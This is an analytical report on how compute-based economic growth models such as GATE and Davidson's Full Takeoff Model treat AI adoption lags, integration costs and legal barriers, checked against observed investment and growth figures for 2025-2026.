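# Adoption lags, intangible capital and legal barriers in compute-based models of AI and economic growth

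## What separates an AI capability from economic output

Economic growth models describe how an economy's output depends on workers, capital such as machines and buildings, and the technology that combines the two. Newer, compute-based growth models add computing power. In these models, more computing power and better algorithms yield more capable AI, the AI takes over work that people do now, and output rises with the total amount of work done. Two examples are *GATE* (2025), from the research institute Epoch AI, and Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model. But turning a trained AI model into higher output involves steps that take time and money, and some of them may never happen. A friction is anything that delays, limits or adds cost to the use of an AI capability in production.

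Most of these models treat all the economy's labour as a range of tasks that either people or AI perform. A task is a unit of work, such as reading an invoice or deciding whether to pay a claim. Total factor productivity measures how well the economy turns inputs into output, and is defined as output per unit of combined labour and capital. A bakery that makes 10% more bread with the same bakers and ovens has raised its total factor productivity by 10%.

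Many economists class AI, like electricity, as a general-purpose technology, meaning one that most of the economy uses, that keeps improving, and that prompts further inventions. *The Agentic Economy* (2026) draws on the economists Bresnahan and Trajtenberg (1995) for the point that growth from such a technology depends on complementary innovation in the industries that use it. Both this innovation and the spread of the technology take time. The share of possible users who have adopted a new technology usually follows an S-shaped curve over time. It rises slowly while few have tried the technology, rises quickly as others copy them, and then levels off, though not necessarily at 100%. Zvi Griliches plotted such curves in 1957 for hybrid corn on American farms.

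### One insurance claim

Allianz's *When the storm clears, so should the claim queue* describes Project Nemo, a system the insurer launched in Australia in July 2025 to handle food-spoilage claims of up to 500 Australian dollars. Seven AI agents divide the work of planning the workflow, handling data security, checking the policy, checking the weather, looking for signs of fraud, calculating the payment, and reviewing the process and summarizing it for a human claims handler, who decides whether to pay. The agents finish in less than five minutes. Allianz reports that the whole claim still takes between a few hours and a day, down from several days, so nearly all the remaining time falls outside the AI's part of the work.

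An insurer first needs access to a model, which requires a contract, enough computing capacity, and the right to feed customers' data into it. Access to ordinary commercial models is now relatively easy to get. *The Deployment Wall* (2026), a framework for diagnosing corporate AI projects, assumes that the leading models are broadly available, so differences in results must come from differences between firms. However, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organisation RAND, notes that legal, regulatory or strategic constraints may keep a very capable system inside the organisation that built it for some time.

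Integration is harder. Insurers run on old policy, billing and claims software, and PYMNTS's *AI Agents Are Now Running the Back Office at Insurance Giants* points out that nobody designed it for agents that coordinate on their own. Allianz went live in under 100 days, with a deliberately narrow scope. Earlier spending also matters. *Organizational Technology Ladders* (2026) finds, from job advertisements, that firms which had treated remote work as a reason to build technical and managerial skills were better placed to deploy generative AI afterwards. (Job advertisements show what a firm means to hire for. They miss the employee who simply starts using a chatbot.)

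Once the software runs, somebody has to redesign the work around it by deciding which claims go to the agents, what the claims handlers do instead, and how to detect the agents' mistakes. Allianz's *For People. For Pets. For Trust* describes training staff to interpret and challenge the AI's recommendations, and dashboards that compare those recommendations with actual claim outcomes. Projects tend to fail at this stage. Everett Rogers, whose theory of how innovations spread is the standard one, divided adoption into knowledge, persuasion, decision, implementation and confirmation, and *The Deployment Wall* credits him with the finding that most failures come in the last two stages, after the decision to adopt. A survey that counts decisions to adopt will therefore overstate how much production has changed.

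The law may also restrict who can settle a claim. The North Carolina General Assembly's *Claims handling for portable consumer electronic devices*, a section of the state's insurance law, defines an automated system that can produce the final resolution of a claim. The definition applies only to policies that cover nothing except portable electronics such as phones, laptops and cameras, so it excludes claims for spoiled food. Only licensed adjusters, licensed insurance sellers or people under their supervision may use the system, and each supervisor may oversee at most 25 people.

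*States Continue Efforts to Regulate AI in Healthcare* (Silverboard, Barrera and Ryan, 2026) finds a common principle in the 2026 state laws on health insurance: AI may assist an insurer, but may not be the sole basis for denying care. Georgia expressly lets insurers automate work on prior authorisation (approval before treatment), but requires a licensed provider to approve any denial. Such laws split coverage decisions into two tasks. Denying care is legally reserved, meaning that a human, or a licensed human, must perform it or sign it off, while approving care stays largely open to software. The rules also vary by state. In Florida, a broader bill, *Mandatory Human Reviews of Insurance Claim Denials* (2026), died in the state Senate in March.

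Even where the law allows automation, staff and customers may not want it. Allianz keeps a human involved in every Nemo payout "by design", citing a commitment to trust rather than any legal requirement. Yet Allianz reports that fully automated processing handled 49.7% of claims in its German pet-insurance business in 2025, so the same company automates to different degrees with much the same technology. Public concern can also lead to new laws. PYMNTS links the push for rules on health insurers to a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters were very or extremely concerned about AI.

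Even if the claim clears all of this, the economy has not yet produced more. The 250 dollars moves from the insurer to the customer, and the insurer settles the same number of claims as before, but a claims handler now has some hours free. Output rises when the handler spends those hours on something else of value, such as the complicated storm claims that Allianz says its staff can now turn to, or finds other work. That reallocation is slow as well. *AI and jobs* (2025), a review of the evidence, found that the effects of generative AI in labour-force surveys and administrative data were modest compared with those in experiments, likely because firms had not yet made the organisational changes and complementary investments on which the larger gains depend.

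### Capability share and realised automation share

The capability share is the share of tasks that AI could perform at a given date. The realised automation share is the share that AI actually performs in production at that date. In a model without frictions, the two shares are equal, so AI performs each task in production as soon as it is able to.

In March 2026, the AI company Anthropic made a rough estimate of the gap between what language models could do and what its own Claude models were being used for at work. It measured capability with scores that Eloundou and colleagues had assigned in 2023. A task got full marks if a language model could make it at least twice as fast, and half marks if the model would need extra software. Anthropic measured use by counting tasks that appeared often enough in work-related use of Claude, giving full weight to automated use and half weight to use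 that helps a person. In computing and mathematical occupations, capability came to 94% and use to 33%. The task of authorising drug refills and passing prescription information to pharmacies had a full capability score, but Anthropic had never seen Claude do it. Its general explanations for such gaps include legal constraints, software requirements and the need for human checking.

The 94% figure counts tasks that AI could help people do twice as fast, which is a lower bar than performing them, so it tends to overstate the share of tasks AI can perform. It also reflects the models of early 2023, which tends to understate that share. The 33% figure excludes AI from all but one company. The gap between the two figures is large enough to remain after substantial corrections, but neither is accurate enough to use in a growth model without adjustment.

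Sarma and colleagues distinguish three dates: when a capability exists, when products and workflows use it, and when productivity or employment measurably changes. Separating these dates resolves some disagreements, since a computer scientist who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on labour until 2045 could both be right.

### Delays, ceilings and costs

Three kinds of friction keep the share of tasks AI actually performs below the share it could perform. Delays postpone the final level of adoption without changing it, ceilings permanently exclude AI from some tasks, and costs use up resources during adoption.

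Delays in adopting AI can slow growth as well as postpone it, depending on how much they vary. If every task is automated exactly ten years after AI becomes able to do it, automation follows the same path ten years later. If some firms take two years and others thirty, automation is spread over a longer period, which lowers the average growth rate during that period. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, set the threshold for "explosive" growth at 30% a year. If AI eventually multiplies output by 100, average growth is about 58% a year when the increase takes 10 years, 26% when it takes 20, and 12% when it takes 40, so only the 10-year case exceeds the threshold.

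For ceilings, the same authors offer a toy model. Output Y comes from a continuum of tasks, each with input I<sub>i</sub>:

$$Y = A\left(\int_0^1 I_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{1/\rho}$$

Here A is productivity and ρ is the substitution parameter, which sets how far plenty of one task can make up for scarcity of another. Below zero, scarce tasks hold output back. Before automation the best plan is to spread the total input I evenly, which gives Y = AI. Now let AI supply unlimited input to every task except a fraction f that stays closed to it. With ρ negative, the unlimited tasks drop out of the integral, and all the original input can move to the closed tasks, so that each gets I/f. Output becomes

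$$Y = A\,I\,f^{(1-\rho)/\rho}$$

and the last factor is the multiple by which output rises. For several values of f and ρ it comes to:

| Share of tasks that never open (f) | ρ = −0.4 | ρ = −1 | ρ = −2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 128 | 16 | 8 |
| 10% | 3,160 | 100 | 32 |
| 5% | 35,800 | 400 | 89 |

When ρ is −1, opening the first half of all tasks to AI multiplies output by 4, and opening the next 40% multiplies it by a further 25. Because the last tasks to open add the most output, keeping a small share of tasks closed permanently can matter more than a long delay in opening the early ones. Tasks may stay closed because of law or consumer preference. People still pay to watch humans play chess, though computers play better, and some will want a human therapist or teacher however capable the software is.

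The multiples in the table are generous because they assume that AI can supply unlimited input to each task. Erdil and Besiroglu point out that if AI could supply only nine times the present human input to each task, even full automation would raise output no more than about tenfold. They regard −2 as a pessimistic value for ρ. They also admit that they have no good information about f, on which the table depends heavily.

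Costs are the hardest category to separate from the others, because a cost can also act as a delay or a ceiling. Staff who spend a year rebuilding the claims process are not settling claims during that year, so output elsewhere falls before any gain arrives. A high enough cost delays adoption by making a firm wait, and it becomes a ceiling if the project would never pay for itself. For example, a few months of engineering may make sense for a kind of claim that arrives by the thousand after every storm, but not for one that arrives thirty times a year.

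A legal rule can also change from one kind of barrier to another. A law that requires a licensed person to approve each denial is a ceiling while it stands and a delay if the legislature later repeals it, and the reviewers' wages are a cost in the meantime. A forecaster has to decide which of these to assume, and early data will not show which is right. A realised share of 10% that is climbing quickly fits both an S-curve that flattens at 100% and one that flattens at 40%. The two curves can stay close together for years before they diverge and lead to very different economies.

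### The dispute over frictions

Critics say that compute-based models skip the steps between AI capability and economic output. The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor, in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that a long causal chain separates the two, and that benefits arrive when people deploy AI, not when they develop it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* argues that the need to build products, change workflows and navigate regulation slows this process. One reply is that AI spreads faster than earlier technologies did. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report*, write that people have adopted it faster than the personal computer, with at least 700 million using leading systems each week. Some proponents also expect very capable systems to solve their own deployment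 problems. However, weekly user counts mostly measure access, and a claims handler can use a chatbot without any change in how the insurer settles claims.

Other defenders answer that frictions delay growth but don't prevent it. Erdil and Besiroglu concede that long delays are possible, but think it unlikely that regulation will block explosive growth, because gains on that scale would give governments strong reasons to allow deployment. They cite England's attempt to keep its industrial machinery and skilled workers from leaving the country, which smugglers defeated from the 1780s until repeal in the 1840s. The analogy is loose, since those bans tried to keep machines from foreigners, while a licensing rule binds domestic firms whose records a regulator can inspect. Their argument has force against frictions that only cause delay, but much less against a ceiling that voters or customers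 choose to keep. Even delays considerably weaken a forecast of growth rates, because it depends on when the growth happens.

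## How compute-based growth models turn a trained model into deployed workers

Compute-based growth models seldom have a separate parameter for their assumption about deployment, but the assumption is easy to find. Every such model contains an expression for the capability share and a production function, the formula that turns inputs such as labour and capital into output. If the capability share goes straight into the production function, the model assumes immediate deployment. A model with an adoption friction uses a second, smaller share instead.

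*GATE* is a good first case because all its equations are public. One part of the model turns investment into effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. A second part calculates which tasks AI can do with that compute, and a third calculates economic output. Some of that output pays for more computing power. A single imaginary decision-maker, called a social planner, allocates everything to give people the most valuable stream of consumption over time.

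### From computing power to feasible tasks

The automation function is the assumed relation between effective compute and the share of tasks AI can perform. In *GATE* (equation 13) it has three pieces:

$$f(C)=\begin{cases} f_{\text{init}} & \text{if } C\le T/10^{\Delta}\\[4pt] f_{\text{init}}+(1-f_{\text{init}})\,\dfrac{\log C-\log (T/10^{\Delta})}{\log T-\log (T/10^{\Delta})} & \text{if } T/10^{\Delta}<C\le T\\[8pt] 1 & \text{if } C>T\end{cases}$$

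C measures how capable the best AI is, in FLOP (floating-point operations, or single arithmetic steps). The variable f<sub>init</sub> is the share of tasks that machines already do when the simulation starts, and T is the compute at which AI can do every task. The "FLOP gap", Δ, is the number of tenfold increases in compute between the point where AI can start doing new tasks and T. Within the gap, each tenfold increase lets AI do the same additional share of tasks.

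By default, T is 10<sup>36.5</sup> FLOP, f<sub>init</sub> is 10%, and the gap is about six factors of ten. AI can do no additional tasks until C reaches 10<sup>30.5</sup> FLOP, and each tenfold increase after that adds 15 percentage points to the share of tasks it can do. At 10<sup>33.5</sup> FLOP, halfway through the gap, that share is 55%. For comparison, the largest training run at the start of the simulation uses 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP.

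Training is only part of C. A smaller model can sometimes do a harder task if it runs for longer, for instance by trying many answers and keeping the best. With the default settings, running compute can substitute for at most about a 316-fold increase in training compute, and this takes 100,000 times more running compute. AI can therefore do new tasks sooner, but needs much more compute to run.

The function depends only on compute. Its default for T comes from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 estimates, which she made by comparing AI training with biological benchmarks such as the human brain. These estimates cover what it takes to build the AI but don't cover how long an insurer needs to start using it.

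*GATE* sets the starting value, f<sub>init</sub>, so that the model's spending on compute matches the share of world output actually spent on it, which makes f<sub>init</sub> a rough measure of use. After that, f rises with capability alone. It therefore starts close to the share of tasks that AI has actually automated and becomes the share that AI could automate. Anyone who adds an adoption lag has to decide which of these the initial 10% represents.

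### From feasible tasks to digital workers

A digital worker is the amount of running AI that does as much of a task as one human worker. The number of them on task i (equation 14) is

$$N_i(t)=\frac{C_{I,i}(t)}{R_i(t)}$$

where C<sub>I,i</sub> is the computing power that the planner gives to running AI on that task, and R<sub>i</sub> is the computing power that one digital worker needs there. Tasks run from 0, the easiest for AI, to 1, the hardest. A second formula (equation 15) sets the requirement:

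$$s_i=\max\{1,\;B_i/C_T\},\qquad R_i=s_i^{\,m}\cdot 10^{\gamma_0+\gamma_1 i}$$

The first factor is a penalty for using an undersized model. By default, it is the square of the shortfall s<sub>i</sub>, which compares B<sub>i</sub>, the training compute that the task calls for, with C<sub>T</sub>, the compute used in the largest training run so far. The last factor is the minimum compute needed to run a digital worker for a year. It ranges from 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP for the easiest task to 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP for the hardest, a billionfold difference.

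A digital worker doing a task exactly halfway along the range needs about 3 × 10<sup>19</sup> FLOP a year. The world's initial budget for running AI, 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP a year, would support about 300 million of these workers if a model with enough training compute existed. If the best model had only a tenth of the training compute the task requires, each worker would need 100 times as much compute to run, and the same budget would support about 3 million.

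In the formula, the only cost of a digital worker is computing power. There is no term for connecting the AI to an old claims system, training the staff who check it, or the months a firm spends working out which jobs to give it. A digital worker therefore costs the same in a bank with forty-year-old software as in a new company that has built everything around AI.

### The step from feasible to performed

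Within a task, human and digital workers simply add up (equation 27). Write X<sub>i</sub> for the amount of work done on task i. (The paper writes T<sub>i</sub>, but it also uses T for the compute threshold.)

$$X_i(t)=\begin{cases} L_i(t)+N_i(t) & \text{if } i\le f(t)\\ L_i(t) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

L<sub>i</sub> is the number of people on the task. Simple addition makes humans and AI perfect substitutes inside a task that AI can do, so that one digital worker replaces one person exactly. Across tasks they are far from perfect substitutes, as the formula for total output (equation 28) shows:

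$$Y(t)=A\left(\int_0^{f(t)}\big(L_i+N_i\big)^{\rho}\,di+\int_{f(t)}^{1}L_i^{\rho}\,di\right)^{(1-\alpha-\mu)/\rho}K(t)^{\alpha}F^{\mu}$$

K is physical capital, and F, which the default settings switch off, is anything in fixed supply, such as land. The exponent α, 0.35 by default, sets how much capital matters. The substitution parameter ρ works as it does in Erdil and Besiroglu's toy model, and its default here is −0.65.

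The deployment assumption is in the upper limit of the first integral, which is f(t), the same share of tasks that the automation function derives from computing power. A model with slow adoption would need a smaller limit, and human workers would keep the tasks between that limit and f(t) even though AI could do them.

The exact moment at which a feasible task becomes a performed one comes slightly earlier, in a constraint on the planner (equation 21):

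$$C_{I,i}(t)=0\quad\text{for } i>f(t)$$

The planner can assign computing power to a task only once AI can do it, and then in any amount the total budget allows. That computing power becomes digital workers, and the workers produce output, within the same one-year step of the simulation. The model reduces all the stages that an insurer goes through, from signing a contract to redesigning the claims process and getting permission, to one reallocation of computing power.

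The planner in *GATE* may still assign few digital workers at first to a task that has only just become feasible. Such a task can carry a runtime compute penalty of up to 100,000, and computing power used on it is not available for other tasks or for training. In the model, only this trade-off can keep actual AI work behind what AI could do. It weakens as computing power grows, and it does not depend on the law or on how firms are organised.

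A user could try to imitate slow adoption by raising T instead of changing the model's structure. However, a higher T raises the training compute that each unopened task requires, so it also raises the running-cost penalty in the formula for R<sub>i</sub>, and it changes how much the planner wants to spend on training. The economy would then respond as though AI were weaker and more expensive, when the user meant to represent AI that is strong, cheap and unused.

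### What the model's own frictions slow down

*GATE* includes frictions, some of them severe. Expanding computing hardware quickly is costly because chip factories take years to build and depend on specialised suppliers. Under the default settings, new hardware costs about twice what it would without this friction if a year's additions equal 25% of the existing stock, almost four times as much at 50%, and ten times as much at 100%. Since 30% of the stock wears out or becomes obsolete each year, even the hardware needed to keep the stock constant costs 2.3 times its frictionless price. A separate limit on heat from computing matters only at enormous scale.

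Other physical capital, such as buildings and machinery, has a milder version of the same cost. An economy that spent the value of its entire capital stock on new capital in one year would lose 27% of the money to adjustment and keep 73% as capital. (The paper's explanation of the parameter puts the loss at around 70%, which does not fit its own equation and seems to swap the two figures.)

These costs slow the building of data centres, factories and offices. They do not apply to deployment, so an insurer that already has the servers, the offices and a capable model pays nothing further to automate a claim.

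Three options affect other parts of the process:

- **Labour reallocation.** By default, workers whose task AI takes over spread themselves evenly over the remaining tasks at once. The alternative setting ties every worker to one task for good. This slows output and leaves the date of automation almost alone.
- **Investor uncertainty.** The planner considers several automation functions that look alike at first, all but one of which flatten out before AI can do everything. Doubt about which is true reduces investment in AI, so capability arrives later.
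- **The R&D wedge.** Firms capture only part of the benefit of their research. With the default setting of 8, the planner acts as if research spending on chips and algorithms had an eighth of its true effect, and so spends less. Hardware and software improve more slowly as a result.

The labour option, which sets whether workers can move between tasks, can make a large difference to output. Suppose AI can do half of all tasks and supplies unlimited digital workers for them, while physical capital stays fixed. If people can move, the staff on each remaining task doubles, and with the default settings output rises to 3.1 times its old level. If nobody can move, output only doubles. *GATE* says the option typically has modest effects on the path of output growth, which is plausible when full automation follows soon afterwards. But if the economy stays half automated for twenty years, the gap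 in output lasts just as long. Neither extreme is realistic, and the paper lists retraining, job search and moving house among the things it leaves out.

The uncertainty option comes closest to including a ceiling on automation. The planner considers some functions that flatten out at a maximum share of tasks below 100%, but the true function always reaches 100%. The planner discards each pessimistic function once AI passes the level at which it flattens.

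Except for labour reallocation, the frictions delay automation by delaying when AI becomes able to do a task. A user who raises them all can delay AI's ability to draft contracts by a decade or more, but AI still starts drafting them in the same year it becomes able to.

The growth model does not include laws that restrict which jobs AI may do. The paper's limitations section mentions regulations that could restrict the automation of certain occupations, such as lawyers and judges, and lists them among the bottlenecks that future releases may include. Users can already simulate policies that affect the supply of AI, such as limits on large training runs or taxes on hardware, but not a law that allows a powerful AI model to exist while forbidding it to sign off on medical decisions.

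*GATE* holds A, the economy's general level of technology, constant, so AI cannot speed up research outside chips and algorithms, and ordinary technical progress stops too. Some other omissions exaggerate growth, but this one may make the estimates too conservative, according to the paper. The model's growth estimates therefore aren't a reliable upper limit from which to subtract the effects of frictions. In its guide to the model, Epoch AI describes the results as conditional forecasts and trusts the qualitative patterns more than the numbers, which seems right.

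### What "readily" hides in Davidson's model

Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how many years will pass between AI that could readily take over 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could take over all of them. Cognitive tasks are those the human brain does, so a plumber's job includes a cognitive task when he diagnoses a leak, but not when he turns the wrench. Davidson weights tasks by their economic value in 2020, measured by what people earned doing them.

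His Full Takeoff Model resembles *GATE*, which borrowed the FLOP gap from it. According to the *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, it has three production functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research, and software research. More automation in any of them makes effective compute grow faster, which leads to more automation. Hardware also takes time, because new chips have to be manufactured before AI can run on them, and the model's users can add a delay between designing a chip and producing it. Investment accelerates only after a "wake-up", when people notice what AI could be worth.

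Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report* puts part of its treatment of deployment in a definition, where it is less visible. The report defines AI as able to "readily" perform a task only if the necessary engineering and workflow changes would be profitable and organisations could complete them within a year if they made them a priority. This excludes an AI that could do the task only after a long and expensive reorganisation.

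Project Nemo would probably qualify, since Allianz finished the work well within a year and presumably expects it to be profitable. The definition would then count handling small food-spoilage claims as a task that AI can readily perform, even at insurers that have not begun the work, because it depends on how long the work would take and not on when anyone starts.

To automate a task fully, AI also needs enough running compute to replace all the people who do it. In Davidson's example, if people write a billion emails a day, AI must be able to write more than a billion of similar quality. Davidson's model treats the task as automated as soon as both requirements are met. He acknowledges this as a weakness, because regulation, resistance from incumbents or just the small effort of fitting AI into a workflow could leave a task with humans after AI could readily do it.

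The model also reassigns workers without delay. It divides them evenly among the tasks that AI has not yet taken over, and redivides them whenever AI takes over another. A translator whose work disappears is immediately productive at another task, with no retraining or unemployment.

A simplified version of the production function shows how much depends on this. With capital K, human labour L, effective compute C and a share f of cognitive tasks automated, Davidson writes world output as

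$$Y=K^{0.5}\,L^{0.5(1-f)}\,C^{0.5f}$$

The contribution of growing compute to output growth is then 0.5 × f × g, where f is the share of cognitive tasks AI performs and g is the growth rate of effective compute. If g is 100% a year and AI performs 60% of cognitive tasks, the contribution is 30% a year, the usual threshold for explosive growth. If AI could perform 60% but firms use it for only 20%, the contribution falls to 10% a year with the same models and chips. This version leaves out the bottlenecks that scarce tasks create, so f must be higher in the full model to produce the same growth, but it plays the same role.

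Including some friction in the definition of capability is defensible because it stops the model from counting tasks that AI could do only in a laboratory.

One problem is that the model measures obstacles to adoption in training compute instead of time. If a task needs a more capable, more self-reliant AI before firms can adopt it within a year, the model gives that task a higher training compute requirement. In one of Davidson's worked examples, effective compute grows at a continuous rate of 110% a year, so a tenfold increase takes about two years. A task that needs ten times more compute because it is awkward to integrate could therefore be automated about two years later. If compute growth tripled, the same obstacle would cause a delay of about eight months. Some delays might shrink like that, because better AI can do more of the integration itself. But a three-year procurement cycle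 or a licensing law that only a legislature can change would not, and the model has no way to represent a delay in calendar time between capability and use.

The changes to workflows also have to be profitable, yet the formula for output doesn't subtract their cost or account for the work of the engineers who rebuild the claims system. And because the test produces one result per task for the whole economy, it doesn't separate a large insurer that would soon profit from automating a type of claim from a small one that never would. Such differences are a large part of why adoption follows an S-shaped curve.

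Difficulty integrating AI into jobs can make takeoff more sudden. It delays the first 20% of automation a great deal but the last few per cent hardly at all, because nobody has to rearrange a job around an AI that can do all of it. Davidson considers a toy case with 100 basic tasks, in which every job needs 90 of them and partly automating a job is practical only once AI can do 80 of the 90. If AI masters the tasks one at a time in random order, there is very little automation for a long while, and then almost all jobs become practical to automate, at least partly, at about the same time.

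He sees this as a reason to expect a smaller FLOP gap. His best guess is that the 20% and 100% marks are about four factors of ten apart, though one or eight would not surprise him. More friction therefore shortens the measured takeoff in this framework, which is coherent because the measure starts when AI *could readily* do 20% of the work. Readers who take it to mean the time over which workplaces change will get the effect of friction backwards.

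### Capability takeoff and impact takeoff

Davidson guards against that reading by separating two kinds of takeoff. Capability takeoff is how quickly AI improves as it approaches and passes human abilities. Impact takeoff is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows from significant to transformative. He uses "transformative" to mean a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a tenfold increase in the rate of economic growth.

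Adoption can proceed faster or slower than AI capability improves. Suppose AI becomes able to do 20% of cognitive tasks in 2030 and all of them in 2034. If the first group takes two years to adopt and the last group takes twenty, adoption runs from 2032 to 2054. If early AI is hard to use and takes ten years to adopt, but later AI is easy enough to use that it takes seven, adoption runs only from 2040 to 2041. The same four years of progress in AI can therefore go with an economic transition of 22 years or one year, depending on how the lag changes. A forecaster who knew only the average lag could say little about which to expect.

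The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives the model's best-known result, a measure of capability: a median of 3.6 years from AI that could readily automate 20% of the cognitive tasks in producing goods and services to AI that could automate all of them, provided that full automation becomes possible before 2100. The simulations also estimate economic impact, such as how long world economic growth takes to rise from 5% to 20% a year. Davidson warns that the impact estimates leave out various possible delays, and he trusts them less than the capability estimates because they require extra assumptions about regulation, physical equipment and the tedious work of integration.

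The missing delays affect the model's capability forecast as well as its impact measures. Output in the model funds computing power, and automation speeds up the research that improves it. If firms were slower to use AI, there would be less output to invest, and the next generation of AI would come later. Davidson expects this effect to be limited, because he doubts that regulation and integration will cause large delays in AI research and chip manufacturing. If he is right, modelers could add a lag to the production of ordinary goods and leave most of the capability forecast intact. Otherwise, they would have to build the lag into the feedback loop between AI deployment and AI progress, because correcting the growth figures afterwards would not be enough.

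### A common assumption across the models

*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, presents a similar model. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially everything people can.) *GATE* describes its automation function as similar to theirs. It also says they share with Davidson the core assumption that AI trained with more compute can automate more complex tasks, which links growth in computing power directly to AI's economic impact. Under this assumption, a task's complexity determines when AI automates it, with no separate stage for adoption.

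The assumption fixes the order of automation as well as its speed. In *GATE*, economic incentives can change when a task is automated but never which task comes next. In practice the order is different. Anthropic never saw Claude authorise drug refills, though this is easier than much of the programming for which people use AI heavily. When law or liability blocks an easy task, delaying the whole automation curve won't reproduce this pattern. A model would have to leave some easier tasks unautomated after AI has automated harder ones, and neither *GATE* nor the Full Takeoff Model does this.

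In the table, "hidden" means that the friction affects the definition of what AI can do but appears in no equation of its own.

| Friction | *GATE* | Full Takeoff Model |
|---|---|---|
| Slow or costly expansion of computing hardware | Included | Included |
| Too little computing power to run AI on every feasible task | Included | Included |
| Hesitant investors | Included as an option | Included, through the "wake-up" |
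| Time to redesign work and connect software | Absent | Hidden in "readily", which allows up to a year |
| Cost of that redesign | Absent | Hidden in "readily", and never subtracted from output |
| Delay before firms begin | Absent | Absent |
| Workers slow to change tasks | Included as an option, in which nobody ever moves | Absent |
| Legal limits on using AI for a task | Absent, left for later versions | Absent |
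| Resistance from staff or established firms | Absent | Absent |

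## Comparing the simulations with observed investment and growth

A missing friction matters if adding it would change a model's results by more than varying the model's other uncertain inputs does. Modelers can check this by comparing simulations with what happened, and by switching on the model's existing frictions to see how much the results change. *GATE* allows both checks, and because its simulations start in 2025, modelers can now compare them with almost two years of actual investment and growth.

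### The default run and the add-ons

*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), published three months after Epoch AI released the model, describes a default run in which the world economy grows by 23% in 2027. Growth can exceed 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks, and it passes 30%, the threshold for explosive growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70% of them. The optimal AI investment for 2025 is about $25 trillion, or 24% of world output. Making tasks much poorer substitutes for one another usually didn't prevent the surge. Potlogea and Ho, who both worked on the model, call the 2027 figure far too aggressive to be plausible.

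The investment is so large because the potential gain is even larger. People worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year from work, and much of that would go to AI that could do every task. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year, spending $25 trillion to bring it forward by more than six months pays off, ignoring discounting.

To temper these results, Potlogea and Ho switched on all three of the model's optional frictions. They set the R&D wedge at 10, made the planner believe there was a 50% chance that AI would never get beyond 30% of tasks, and stopped workers from changing tasks. With these frictions, the simulated economy grew by 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks, about as fast as East Asian economies grew at their twentieth-century peak. Growth still became explosive at around full automation, meaning the point when AI can do every task, whether or not it performs them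 all.

They regard the growth result as quite robust. This run is weaker evidence for that than it looks, because two of the three frictions disappear before explosive growth starts. The planner stops believing in the 30% limit once AI passes it, so no investor doubt remains at 40%. The ban on changing tasks holds output back only while some tasks still need people, so it has no effect at full automation. The R&D wedge lasts, but it affects only research spending. A licensing law, by contrast, could still hold output back when AI can do every task.

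### Actual investment and growth

Actual AI investment has grown fast but remains far below the simulated figure. *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026) reports that five large technology companies (Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together made capital investments of over $400 billion in 2025, about four times as much as in 2020, and are projected to invest over $800 billion in 2026. These totals leave out other companies and include some spending that has little to do with AI. But even if the true worldwide figure for 2025 was $800 billion, the default run exceeds it about thirtyfold. Investor doubt and the R&D wedge together lower the simulated figure from 24% of world output to about 15%, or roughly $16 trillion, which is still about twenty times $800 billion.

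The International Monetary Fund (IMF) estimated that world output grew by 3.3% in 2025, as The Express Tribune reported in *IMF forecasts 2026 global GDP growth at 3.3%*. The IMF's *World Economic Outlook, April 2026* forecast growth of 3.1% in 2026 and 3.2% in 2027, assuming that the war then under way stayed limited. Its *World Economic Outlook Update, July 2026* described growth as steady but uneven, with demand for AI raising growth in the countries that supply the technology.

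Building data centres adds to growth whether or not they are used to run AI. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimated this effect for the United States with the Federal Reserve's main model of the economy. Data centres and their equipment cost about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP. About half of that is above the earlier trend, and he assumes that three quarters of the extra spending goes on imports, which add nothing to US GDP. By the third quarter of 2026 the build-out had therefore raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

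A year earlier, Furman had calculated that US growth in early 2025 would have been almost zero without data centres and information technology, as Lichtenberg reported in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (2025). That calculation removed a category of spending from the total, while the later one allows for imports and for higher interest rates that discourage other investment. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) also found that the 2025 boom contributed less to US growth once they subtracted imported hardware.

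The import correction doesn't apply to *GATE*, which covers the whole world, because a chip that America imports still counts as output in the country that made it. But neither of Furman's figures measures automation. Growth in *GATE* comes from digital workers, and the closest real-world equivalent is productivity growth. Furman thinks AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs debatable. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, also finds small effects so far, and attributes the recent pickup in productivity to causes that predate the spread of generative AI. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. This measure grew by 0.07% in the year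 to early 2026, while labour productivity grew by about 2.5%.

### Why the gap does not identify slow adoption

Slow adoption, which *GATE* leaves out, does not explain the whole gap, because the simulated growth in 2027 depends on the simulated investment in 2025. The simulated economy grows by 23% after spending trillions of dollars more on AI than the real one did, so its AI is far more capable.

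Under the default automation function, reaching the threshold for new tasks takes a training run of 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP, 200 times the largest at the start of 2025, even when AI runs for as long as the model allows. *GATE* puts the current growth in training compute at 100,000-fold per decade. At that rate, AI would reach the threshold in the second half of 2029, or around the start of 2028 if software progress, which starts at 70% a year in the model, is included. If compute followed its actual trend, AI in the model would therefore automate no new tasks in 2025 or 2026, however quickly firms adopted it.

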